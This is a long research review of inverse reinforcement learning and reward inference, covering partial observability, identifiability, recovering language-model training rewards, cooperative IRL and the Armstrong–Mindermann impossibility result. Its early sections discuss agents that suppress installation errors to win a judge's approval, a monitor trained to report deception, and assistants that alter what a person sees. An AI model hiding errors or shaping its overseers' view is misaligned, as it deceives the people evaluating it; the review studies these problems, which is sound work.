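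The machine may be slightly wrong about the judge's beliefs. If it assumes 0.7 instead of 0.8 for the ducks, it puts the park at 2.13 and the museum at 0.18, which still gives the right plan. If it assumes 0.4, it puts the park at −0.8 and the museum at 3.1, which reverses their order. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of those errors depends on how clearly the judge's beliefs distinguish the possibilities.

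In the CUDA example the ambiguity remains, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback determines only an average of the returns from the two kinds of success, so a return function can fit the feedback and still assign an arbitrarily high value to success with errors suppressed. In a similar example the agent installs NumPy, which leaves no message when it installs successfully unless the agent switches on long logs, which the judge dislikes. A log with no message is also ambiguous here, but no reward function over the states can produce the change in returns that would leave the feedback the same, so the feedback determines the returns up to a constant.

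Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated judge, whose exact choice probabilities they used to fit the reward. Ordinary training produced the wrong plan in all four settings. Training that modelled the judge's beliefs produced the best plan in three. In the fourth, the CUDA setting with the less suspicious judge, the resulting plan still hid errors, as the ambiguity allows. Ambiguity also remained with the more suspicious judge, and the researchers attributed the success there to luck. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but the environments had only a handful of states and the algorithm used an exactly correct model of the judge's beliefs, which no one could expect to have for a real person.

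### Modelling what a judge believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing a judge's beliefs by features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, rather than by probabilities over whole sequences of states, which real judges do not assign. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the value the judge puts on it. When the judge gives feedback, she applies the same values to the features she believes are present.

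In an early experiment that they cite, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding it. If the algorithm knows what the judges thought they saw, it can attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback it describes leaves no ambiguity. This happens, for example, when the judge's beliefs vary enough across all observations to distinguish every combination of features that can occur. In the outing, the café and bench photographs are not enough for this until the ducks are added.

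Nobody has a list of the features a given person uses. Lang and Forré therefore show that a different model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested the idea. Li and colleagues object that methods based on belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not work for open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model to examine the whole trajectory and report deception, to improve what the evaluation covers rather than correct for what the judge missed.

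### Assistants that choose what a person sees

The agents in the log examples maximise a judge's approval. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) instead studies an assistant that maximises a person's true reward, which only the person knows. The person and the assistant both act, and each may see only part of the situation.

This can reverse the incentive to hide errors. In one example, an installation succeeds half the time, and the assistant can switch on logging first. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it has an expected return of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success, which raises the expected return to 0.5, so the best assistant shows her the errors.

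Even so, an assistant that shares her goal sometimes does best by limiting or altering what she sees. Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons:

- The assistant knows something that she doesn't and has no other way to tell her. If only some versions of a package work on her computer, it can remove the others from the list she chooses from.
- It wants to learn her preferences. When she has to choose between two similar machines, it can make one look like a different type and see which she picks.
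- She makes mistakes, and less detail leads to fewer of them.

A calculation with the Boltzmann rule illustrates the last reason. One of two command options is worthless and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. She learns the exact values from a full manual, but from a summary she learns only which option is better, so she treats it as worth 4. With beta at 1, she picks the better option 98 percent of the time after reading the summary, for an average return of 3.93. After reading the manual, she often errs when the better option is worth only 1, and her average return is 3.86.

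The first reason disappears if the assistant can explain what it knows, and the second disappears if she can state her preferences. Emmons and colleagues add that both results assume communication is free and both sides understand it, which is often unrealistic. The third reason can remain even when neither side has private information.

The assistant can learn from her choice of the disguised machine that she prefers the type it looks like, even though she received a different type. An observer who recorded only what she received would draw the wrong conclusion about her preference.

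### Outcomes as they are and as they appear

When people see only part of a situation, their preferences can concern outcomes as they appear or as they are. The walker shows the first kind when she chooses a photograph of a bench over one of a café, and the second when she ranks her father's actual afternoons, with the park first, the café second and the museum last. Her comparisons directly reveal how she values appearances, but an observer needs her beliefs to infer her ranking of outcomes. Similarly, when she acts for herself, her choice shows what she expected from the park, which may differ from what she would have found.

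She may also enjoy a cheerful photograph for itself, just as the judge in the NumPy example really dislikes long logs. Such tastes belong in the true reward. But we can't tell from her feedback alone whether she values the photographs or the afternoons, because someone who cared only about photographs, and valued the bench at 1.15 and the ducks at 1.54, would make the same comparisons.

To tell these apart, someone has to show her what really happened and see whether her judgement changes. If she learns that a bench photograph came from the museum and now ranks that afternoon below the café, her preference was about where her father was. Lang and colleagues mention a practical version of this test, which mixes many cheap judgements based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on the whole trajectory.

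## Reward unknown to the observer: what actions alone reveal

In the classical problem, the demonstrator knows her reward function and the observer sees only states and actions. Suppose the observer also knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the correct behavioural model, and has watched long enough to know how often she takes each action in each state. The behavioural model then largely determines how much of the reward function the observer can recover.

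### The feasible set under optimal behaviour

Ng and Russell began with a demonstrator who always acts optimally. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s onwards under her observed policy. The policy is optimal exactly when she cannot gain by changing a single action, which means that for every state s and action a,

average over s' of [R(s, a, s') + gamma × V(s')] ≤ V(s).

Her policy is optimal if changing a single action never raises the return. If a plan departs from her policy several times, we can undo the departures one by one, starting with the last, without lowering the return. Discounting makes departures in the distant future negligible.

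Ng and Russell assumed that the reward depends only on the state. Write R for the list of state rewards, P for the matrix of transition probabilities under her policy, and P_a for the matrix when she takes action a everywhere. Then V = R + gamma × P × V, which gives V = (I − gamma × P)^−1 × R, where I is the identity matrix. Every action in a state now brings the same immediate reward, so only the next states matter, and the condition becomes

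(P − P_a) × (I − gamma × P)^−1 × R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The observer knows everything to the left of R, so these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. The reward functions that satisfy them form the feasible set. The all-zero reward always belongs to this set because it makes both sides of every inequality 0. The set also contains any positive multiple of a member and any sum of two members. For a walker who always goes to the park, the condition reduces to two inequalities, which require the park's return to be at least the café's and at least the museum's.

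We can rule out the all-zero reward by also assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Any action she never takes must then be strictly worse, so a walker who never visits the museum cannot have a reward of zero everywhere. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour determines which policies are optimal under this assumption, and that without it, optimal behaviour does not determine even this. In the outing, the assumption lowers the largest possible regret from 1.3 to 0.

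In special cases, optimal behaviour can reveal how all policies rank. If the walker divides her afternoons between the park and the café and never goes to the museum, the park and the café are equally good, and a policy is worse the more often it chooses the museum. Skalse and Abate show that such cases are marginal, and that optimal behaviour is guaranteed to reveal the full ranking only in a problem with one state and two actions.

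### Choosing one reward from the set

An algorithm that must return a single reward function needs a rule for choosing from the feasible set. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a rule.

Margin methods, such as Ng and Russell's heuristics, choose the reward with the largest margin between the demonstrator's action and the next best. The observer has to limit the size of the rewards, since doubling them would double the margin. If every outing's return must lie between 0 and 1.8, the rule gives the park 1.8 and the café and museum 0 each. A machine using this reward sends the walker to the park, but if the park is shut it may send her to the museum, where her regret is 0.5. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) points out two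 more problems. The rule needs a good estimate of the optimal policy, which is hard to get for states the demonstrator rarely visits. Also, in some environments every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no margin to maximise.

Bayesian methods keep the whole feasible set and assign probabilities to its members. Suppose the observer initially considers each return equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.8, independently of the others. After learning that the park is best, the observer expects a return of 1.35 from the park and about 0.68 from each of the other two. The café and museum tie because the prior treated them alike. An observer who initially believed that most people prefer museums would still believe it, because the walker's behaviour gives no evidence about this. Unlike the margin rule, Bayesian methods show the observer how uncertain the estimate is.

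Maximum entropy methods assume that the demonstrator acts with some randomness and choose the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable. If the walker always goes to the park, raising the park's return relative to the other places always makes her observed choices more probable. With returns between 0 and 1.8, this rule therefore picks the same reward as the margin rule. The two rules differ if she sometimes goes elsewhere, because the entropy rule then picks a reward that reproduces how often she visits each place.

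Other rules favour a particular form of reward. According to Shehab and colleagues, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is often used to select a reward that depends only on the state, in the hope that it will transfer well. In the outing example, such a reward has to assign the walker's pleasure at coming home refreshed to the park itself, because home is the same state whichever way she arrives. Their own method, for rewards that vary over time, provably finds a feasible reward with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. This is sensible if the person's tastes are stable, but the behaviour alone cannot confirm that.

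### What random choices add

The ambiguity is much smaller if the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit such behaviour. Take a reward R(s, a) that is already averaged over next states, and let V(s) now be the soft value, which includes the entropy bonus. The probability of an action is

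P(a in s) = exp((Qsoft(s, a) − V(s)) / alpha),

where Qsoft(s, a) = R(s, a) + gamma × average over s' of V(s'). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = alpha × log P(a in s) + V(s) − gamma × average over s' of V(s').

The observer knows the action probabilities but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of states, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. Any choice works because the chosen V is the true soft value under the resulting reward. If g(s) is the true soft value minus the chosen V(s), divided by alpha, then the equation for soft values implies that the smallest g is at least gamma times itself and the largest is at most gamma times itself. Since gamma is below 1, the smallest g cannot be negative and the largest cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere.

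Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards but only n × (k − 1) independent action probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one value of V for each state.

In the outing example, with alpha at 1, the walker chooses the café, museum and park with probabilities 0.26, 0.16 and 0.58. If V is zero everywhere, her reward for each choice is the logarithm of its probability, which gives −1.34, −1.84 and −0.54. Every trip home gets 0, because it is her only option and so has probability 1. Setting V(start) = 2.34 and V(park) = 2 instead, with 0 elsewhere, recovers the original rewards. For example, entering the park gets −0.54 + 2.34 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, and going home from it gets 0 + 2 − 0 = 2.

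Under both rewards, the park's return is 0.8 higher than the café's, and the café's is 0.5 higher than the museum's. Apart from rounding, these differences are the logarithms of the probability ratios, log(0.58 / 0.26) and log(0.26 / 0.16). But the observer cannot tell whether she enjoys the park itself or coming home from it. The observer also cannot tell whether she enjoys going out at all, because all three returns are negative under the first reward and positive under the second. Her choices could show this only if she also had the option of staying at home.

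The free function V is a shaping potential with its sign reversed, so it leaves the policy ordering unchanged. Skalse and Abate extend the result to rewards that depend on the next state, where the observer also cannot detect redistribution of reward across next states. They prove the same for Boltzmann-rational behaviour. An observer with unlimited data and the right model, including the right beta or alpha, therefore always recovers the policy ordering. Acting on the inferred reward in the same environment then causes no regret.

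The demonstrator's randomness has to depend on how good the actions are. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the result of Cao and colleagues also holds for many other bonuses that reward a spread of actions, but it fails for a demonstrator who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. The table compares three walkers with the same rewards.

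| How the walker chooses | Café, museum, park | What the observer can determine |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best outing | 0%, 0%, 100% | The park is best |
| The best outing on 90% of afternoons, a random one otherwise | 3%, 3%, 93% | The park is best |
| Boltzmann-rational with beta at 1, or maximum causal entropy with alpha at 1 | 26%, 16%, 58% | The park leads the café by 0.8, and the café leads the museum by 0.5 |

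### Separating present from future rewards

The remaining ambiguity exists because each choice combines an immediate reward with the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues show that a second demonstrator with the same rewards but a different discount or different dynamics can separate the two. Suppose the walker has a friend with the same tastes but a gamma of 0.5. For the friend, the park's return is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as the café's, so she goes to each equally often. Lowering gamma by 0.4 reduces the park's lead from 0.8 to 0. Coming home from the park must therefore be worth 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 more than coming home from the café, and entering the park must be worth 1 less than entering the café.

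Two constants are still unknown, one for all outward steps and one for all trips home, because both people must make one of each. If the actions' effects vary enough, two policies are enough to determine the reward function up to a single constant.

The two demonstrators' gammas also need to differ substantially. If the friend had a gamma of 0.89, the park's lead would be 0.78 instead of 0.8. An error of 0.02 in measuring either lead could then double the estimated reward for coming home or reduce it to zero.

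A deadline can replace the second demonstrator, because a person with little time left has less future to consider. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward does not change over time and the observer knows the final reward, the way behaviour changes as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, this is guaranteed if the person can stay in her starting state and reach every other state from there, and the deadline allows at least one more step than she needs to reach the most distant state.

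### How many demonstrations it takes

Real observers have limited data. If the walker's 100 recorded afternoons follow the probabilities above, the standard error is about 0.24 for the estimate of the park's lead over the café and about 0.32 for the café's lead over the museum. The second estimate is less precise because it relies on fewer visits. Recording four times as many afternoons would halve both errors.

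*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a similar result for long sequences of decisions when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, as does the gap between the fitted model's predictions of behaviour and the best predictions that any reward of this form could achieve. Earlier guarantees for this kind of gap fell only as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold could take a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. No method can improve much on the new rate for the weights when the dynamics are deterministic and the behavioural model is correct. Errors in weights that hardly affect behaviour count for little in the error measure, so those weights may remain very uncertain.

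Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the logarithm of the observed probabilities as a substitute reward to answer questions that do not depend on the ambiguity. This amounts to setting V to zero. The substitute reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, such as 0.8 between always going to the park and always going to the café.

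To get a single reward function, one can add a normalisation, a convention that selects one member of the class. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If the reference policy is to choose the café and then go home, and its reward is set to 0 at each step, the walker's rewards are 0 for the café, −0.5 for the museum and 0.8 for the park, with 0 for every trip home. This assigns all the pleasure of the park to entering it, which is false but does not affect comparisons between policies in the same environment. Economists often normalise this way when there is an outside option that they can reasonably value at zero.

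The method also provides confidence intervals that are valid, given enough data, when flexible machine learning models estimate the behaviour and the dynamics. Earlier flexible methods generally lacked such intervals. Classical economic methods had them but assumed a specific formula for the reward, so the intervals could be wrong if that formula was wrong.

### Recovering the training rewards of language models

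Language models offer a rare chance to check an inferred reward, because researchers can train a model on a reward they know and then try to recover it from the model's responses. Training from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If k is the strength of the penalty and training finds the best policy, then

reward of a response = k × log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for the prompt.

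This is the walker's log-probability formula with the original model as the baseline. Because the constant differs between prompts, an observer can infer from the responses which of two answers to the same prompt has the higher reward, but not how the rewards of answers to different prompts compare.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to pick out the trained model's response from a group with four responses from the original model. They tested it with five known reward models, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the original. The recovered reward agreed with the known one on 83.8 to 87.8 percent of pairwise comparisons, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.89. The researchers then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these models' responses to those of the models trained on the known rewards 45.8 to 49.2 percent of the time, where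 50 percent would mean no overall preference. The recovered rewards were good enough to reproduce most of the behaviour, even though they disagreed with the known ones on roughly one comparison in seven.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) studied smaller models trained to avoid toxic text, using a known classifier as the reward. Its method gives extra weight to pairs of responses that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. About 6 percent of the output from a model retrained with the inferred rewards was toxic, compared with 9 percent for a standard method and 4 percent for the known reward.

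Their results also show that predicting preferences well is different from recovering the reward. They measured prediction with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, and reward recovery with a STARC distance that is 2 between opposite rewards.

| Method (maximum entropy versions) | F1 score | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on errors found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
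| Extra weight on near-ties and errors found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version with the best F1 score was further from the known reward than the standard method was. Patel and colleagues prove that their stricter treatment of difficult pairs shrinks the feasible set, but a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. In the outing, requiring the park to lead the café by at least 1 would shrink the set but exclude the walker's actual reward, which puts the park ahead by 0.8.

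### When the demonstrator is teaching

So far the demonstrator has acted as though nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a person who knows that a robot will learn from her actions and then act for her. Like the assistants discussed earlier, the robot tries to maximize a reward that only the person knows. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should learn to bring her some rather than adopt her taste for coffee.

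In one example, a person values paperclips at theta each and staples at 1 − theta each, where theta is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of theta equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose theta is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were acting alone. A robot that sees two staples and assumes she is acting alone concludes only that theta is below 0.5. It plans for the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that theta is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each therefore gains her 4.1 on the robot's turn, after a loss of 0.02 on her own.

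The same comparison shows when teaching is worthwhile. Making two paperclips yields a total reward of 2 × theta + 90 × theta = 92 × theta, while making one of each yields 1 + 50 = 51. By symmetry, one of each is therefore best when theta is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and 51/92 (about 0.55). A person acting alone would choose one of each only if theta were exactly 0.5.

An optimal demonstration is thus a poor way to teach when it shows which option is best but not how close the others are. The robot's conclusion that theta is 0.5 is slightly wrong, but the error leads it to do what the demonstrator wants. In the best joint strategy, the robot knows that she is teaching, infers only that theta is between 0.45 and 0.55, and makes the same choice with a correct belief.

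Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid with several areas of high reward. A demonstrator acting alone went straight to the best area and stayed, so the robot learned little about the rest, while a teaching demonstrator visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching led to lower regret. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the demonstrator's behaviour was moderately random. The robot learned nothing if it assumed the behaviour was completely random, and it could not distinguish between the many rewards with the same best route if it assumed the behaviour was perfect.

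The theory assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. More practically, they conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that are easy to learn from, even when the algorithm assumes otherwise.

### Preference as a class of rewards

When the observer has only behaviour and a model, the walker's preference is best defined as the class of all reward functions that would produce the same behaviour under the model. The observer can conclude that the walker prefers one policy to another if every function in the class ranks them that way. Under the optimal model, a walker who always goes to the park prefers it to the café, but the observer cannot tell how she ranks the café against the museum. This differs from indifference and from the preferential gaps discussed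 earlier, because she may rank the two places clearly. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with a known beta, the class determines how she ranks every policy.

Revealed preference in economics similarly assumes that if someone chooses A when B is available, A is at least as good as B for her. This is the optimal model applied to single choices, and it ranks options without showing how strongly she prefers one to another. Economists learn more by observing choices at different prices and budgets, much as the machine in the earlier example learned from offering vouchers. They can also use how often people choose each option. Van der Laan and colleagues note that when gamma is 0, the entropy model reduces to the multinomial logit, a standard economic model of single choices.

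Preference elicitation is the task of finding out which events someone prefers and by how much. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat inverse reinforcement learning as a case where the events unfold over time and the observer does not choose the questions. They also aim to find a policy that serves the person's preferences at least as well as the person's own policy does. For example, the Boltzmann-rational walker gets an average return of 1.39, and a machine that sent her to the park every time would raise it to 1.8.

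Whether this is an improvement depends on why she sometimes goes elsewhere. In the economists' model that Kang describes, each visit is the best choice for her that day. Her own choices are worth 2.34 on average, counting the daily shocks, and a machine that always sent her to the park would reduce this to 1.8. Although both observers infer the same class of rewards from the same record, the one who uses the economists' model should not overrule her and the other should.

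## Reward and rationality both unknown

The observer's inferences from actions alone in the last section depended on knowing how the walker chooses. Without that knowledge, both her reward and her way of choosing are unknown. Suppose she goes to the café every afternoon. The observer can't tell from her visits whether she likes the café best, or likes the park better but never thinks ahead to how refreshed she would feel when she got home from it.

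Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the term "planner" for the function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner is a behavioural model that contains all of a person's biases and errors, and the observer has to infer it instead of assuming it.

### The argument step by step

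1. A person's policy is the output of her planner p applied to her reward function R.
2. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward.
3. Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the policy does not reliably find the right pair.
4. The observer therefore needs assumptions that her behaviour cannot supply.

The proof of step 2 takes one line. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy fits every reward function.

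Suppose the walker always goes to the park because she is rational and has the usual rewards. The table lists four pairs of reward and rationality that fit her behaviour. For each pair, it gives the regret, under her true rewards, of a machine that maximises the inferred reward.

| Planner | Reward function | Returns (café, museum, park) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest return | R | 1, 0.5, 1.8 | 0 |
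| Anti-rational: picks the lowest return | −R | −1, −0.5, −1.8 | 1.3 |
| Fixed rule: always the park, then home | Zero everywhere | 0, 0, 0 | 1.3 |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | 0.9, 0.9, 1.9 | 0 |

Watching her in more situations would not separate these pairs. If the park shuts, she goes to the café, which has the higher return of the two remaining options under R and the lower under −R. The fixed rule can be extended to cover days when the park is shut. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every state, so observing more of her actions would add no information. When the behavioural model is known, however, new environments can reduce the ambiguity.

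The greedy pair causes no regret here only because she makes no mistakes. If she went to the café out of short-sightedness, the café would still be the best outing according to the pair's reward.

### What the regret result proves

Armstrong and Mindermann adapt the regret bound that Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted rewards, replacing the faulty sensor with the unknown planner. Every policy's worst-case regret over all reward functions is at least half that of the worst policy.

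Here the reversed rewards are −R, and her behaviour can never rule them out. A policy's regrets under R and −R always add up to the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, which is 1.3 in the outing example. The regrets are 0 and 1.3 for the park, and 0.8 and 0.5 for the café. The machine can hedge by tossing a coin between the park and the museum, but its expected regret is then 0.65 under either reward.

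A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer objected that this only repeated the earlier theorem. It is also a worst-case result and does not show that −R is likely. An observer with good reason to give −R a low probability would expect much less regret. Scientists often assign such probabilities by favouring simple explanations, so the argument depends mainly on step 3.

### What the simplicity result proves

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

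They prove that degenerate pairs, such as the fixed rule with zero reward, are almost as simple as any pair that fits. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to the simplest pair that fits gives a program for her policy. A second instruction turns that policy into a planner that always returns it, and a third attaches a reward of zero. If each instruction adds at most c symbols, the degenerate pair is at most 3c symbols longer than the simplest one. A similar construction gives the greedy pair.

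They also prove that reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes only a short instruction. The true pair and its anti-rational counterpart therefore have nearly the same complexity.

The conjecture is that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair determines how far each of her actions falls short of what would be best for her, whereas under the fixed-rule pair no action falls short. Describing a real person's pattern of mistakes should take extra symbols, unless there is a simple way to calculate the pattern from her behaviour. The NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted draft called this a strong assumption and warned that the constant c could be large, but later found Armstrong and Mindermann's defence of the assumption convincing.

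The conjecture could still be false. The fixed-rule planner has to contain a full description of her behaviour, and the shortest description might be "apply this biased planner to these tastes". The right pair would then be the simplest of all. Both proofs allow this, since they show only that the right pair can be at most a few short instructions simpler than the degenerate pairs.

A ten-bit advantage in simplicity might be enough to identify the right pair of reward and planner. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so it would favour that pair by about 1,000 to 1. However, margins of this size depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for finding the smallest number might make the anti-rational pair shorter than the rational one.

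### Testing the premises

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the theorem fails in some languages. For example, one could design a language in which the right pair has the program "0" and every other pair has a very long one. Any two languages agree about complexity up to a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This is a gap in the result, but it hardly helps the observer, who would already have to know the right pair to design such a language.

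Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the fixed-rule pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes that pair, but still allows a pair whose planner follows a fixed rule in some states and is rewarded for obedience in the others.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they too could give a degenerate explanation, with an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that will ever happen. Yet simplicity seems to work well in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, notes that the choice between two physical theories makes no practical difference if they always make the same predictions. With preferences, the choice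 does matter. R with a rational planner and −R with an anti-rational one predict the same visits to the park, but a machine that adopts −R will send the walker to the museum.

Observers of real people have other evidence, including what people say. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a spelling bee contestant who gets a word wrong, curses, calls himself an idiot and blushes. Anyone watching would conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly. But the cursing and blushing are also behaviour, and for any reward function there is a planner that would produce them. To use them as evidence, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which favours one planner-reward pair over another even though both produce the same behaviour. In this case, the assumption is that embarrassment shows a person has failed by his own standards. The assumption also needs limits,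 because a machine should not conclude that the contestant's goal in life is to avoid embarrassment.

Looking inside the mind might help more. In another of their examples, Alice calls with a strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She may be trying to win and judging Bob's hand by the cards, or trying to lose to flatter him and judging his hand by how confident he looks. If Alice were a computer program, we could read which calculation she makes, but only if a variable named "card estimate" really is an estimate based on the cards. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. A brain scan could probably show that the walker is not following a fixed list of outings, but an observer would still need a rule for deciding which brain activity counts as wanting and which as planning.

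The strongest reply to the theorem is that people infer one another's goals all the time and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. They also think simplicity becomes useful again once some of these assumptions are made, since the simplest view is that most episodes of shame mean similar things. The theorem still holds, but the practical problem looks much less hopeless, because a machine does not have to discover the assumptions from behaviour if people can supply them.

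### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption that a machine observer knows the demonstrator's reward function in some tasks, and the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In both cases, they also assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks.

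The voucher worth 1.03 that drew the walker from the park to the café shows why known rewards help. If the machine is given the voucher's value, her switch rules out an anti-rational walker with the other rewards reversed. That walker would value the café at −1 + 1.03 = 0.03 and the park at −1.8, so she would have picked the park, the lower of the two.

Shah and colleagues represented the planner by a neural network whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm. When the rewards for 7,000 tasks were known, they trained the network to reproduce the demonstrator's policies in those tasks. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 other tasks until the network's output matched the demonstrator's policy. When they instead assumed that the demonstrator was near-optimal, they first trained the network on a simulated optimal agent and then adjusted the network and the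 rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

Each task was a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The six simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, one that looked only a few steps ahead, one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would lead, and two that overvalued immediate rewards. Of these last two, one gave in to temptation and the other planned a detour to avoid it. Each demonstrator also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The score was the true reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

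| What the algorithm assumed | Average score over 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Only that the demonstrator plans alike in similar tasks | 2.6 |
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0 |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 |
| The demonstrator is near-optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4 |
| Some rewards are known, with biases to be learned | 89.5 |

The algorithm in the top row illustrates the impossibility result because it predicted behaviour best despite learning a nearly worthless reward function. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72 percent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, while no other method exceeded 64 percent.

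Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the learned planner was inaccurate. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm in place of the network scored 98.1 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner also did better than both learning methods on all five biased demonstrators without noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that the learned planner's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That conclusion depends on whether the demonstrator is noisy, since the exact planner scored less than 9 percent on the noisy optimal and noisy overconfident demonstrators.

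Known rewards also raised the average score only slightly, which Shah described as a surprise in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan. They raised the score from about 76 to 98 percent for the noisy demonstrator that gave in to temptation, but lowered it from 86 to 79 percent for the noisy overconfident one.

All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people probably have different biases in different tasks. Tasks in which a real person's rewards are known are also hard to find. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. But this holds only for someone who maximises expected utility, and how people handle probabilities is one of the things the observer wants to test.

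### Later attempts

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward provably approaches the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, this method did at least as well for every demonstrator as the earlier method that learned a planner using known rewards, and its scores were close to the maximum. The earlier method's shortfall therefore seems to have come from the learned planner and not from using known rewards.

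The method can also learn from behaviour that makes no attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82 percent of the distance on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

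This took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a related test with misleading demonstrations, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each reduced the result from 78 percent to 2 percent. Where the labels missed regions that the policy later explored, the inferred reward sometimes led the policy to the wrong place. The method also requires the demonstrator to behave the same way in training and in use. The labels came from a simulator. With a real person, someone would have to specify what she wanted in many tasks before the machine could infer what she wanted in a new one.

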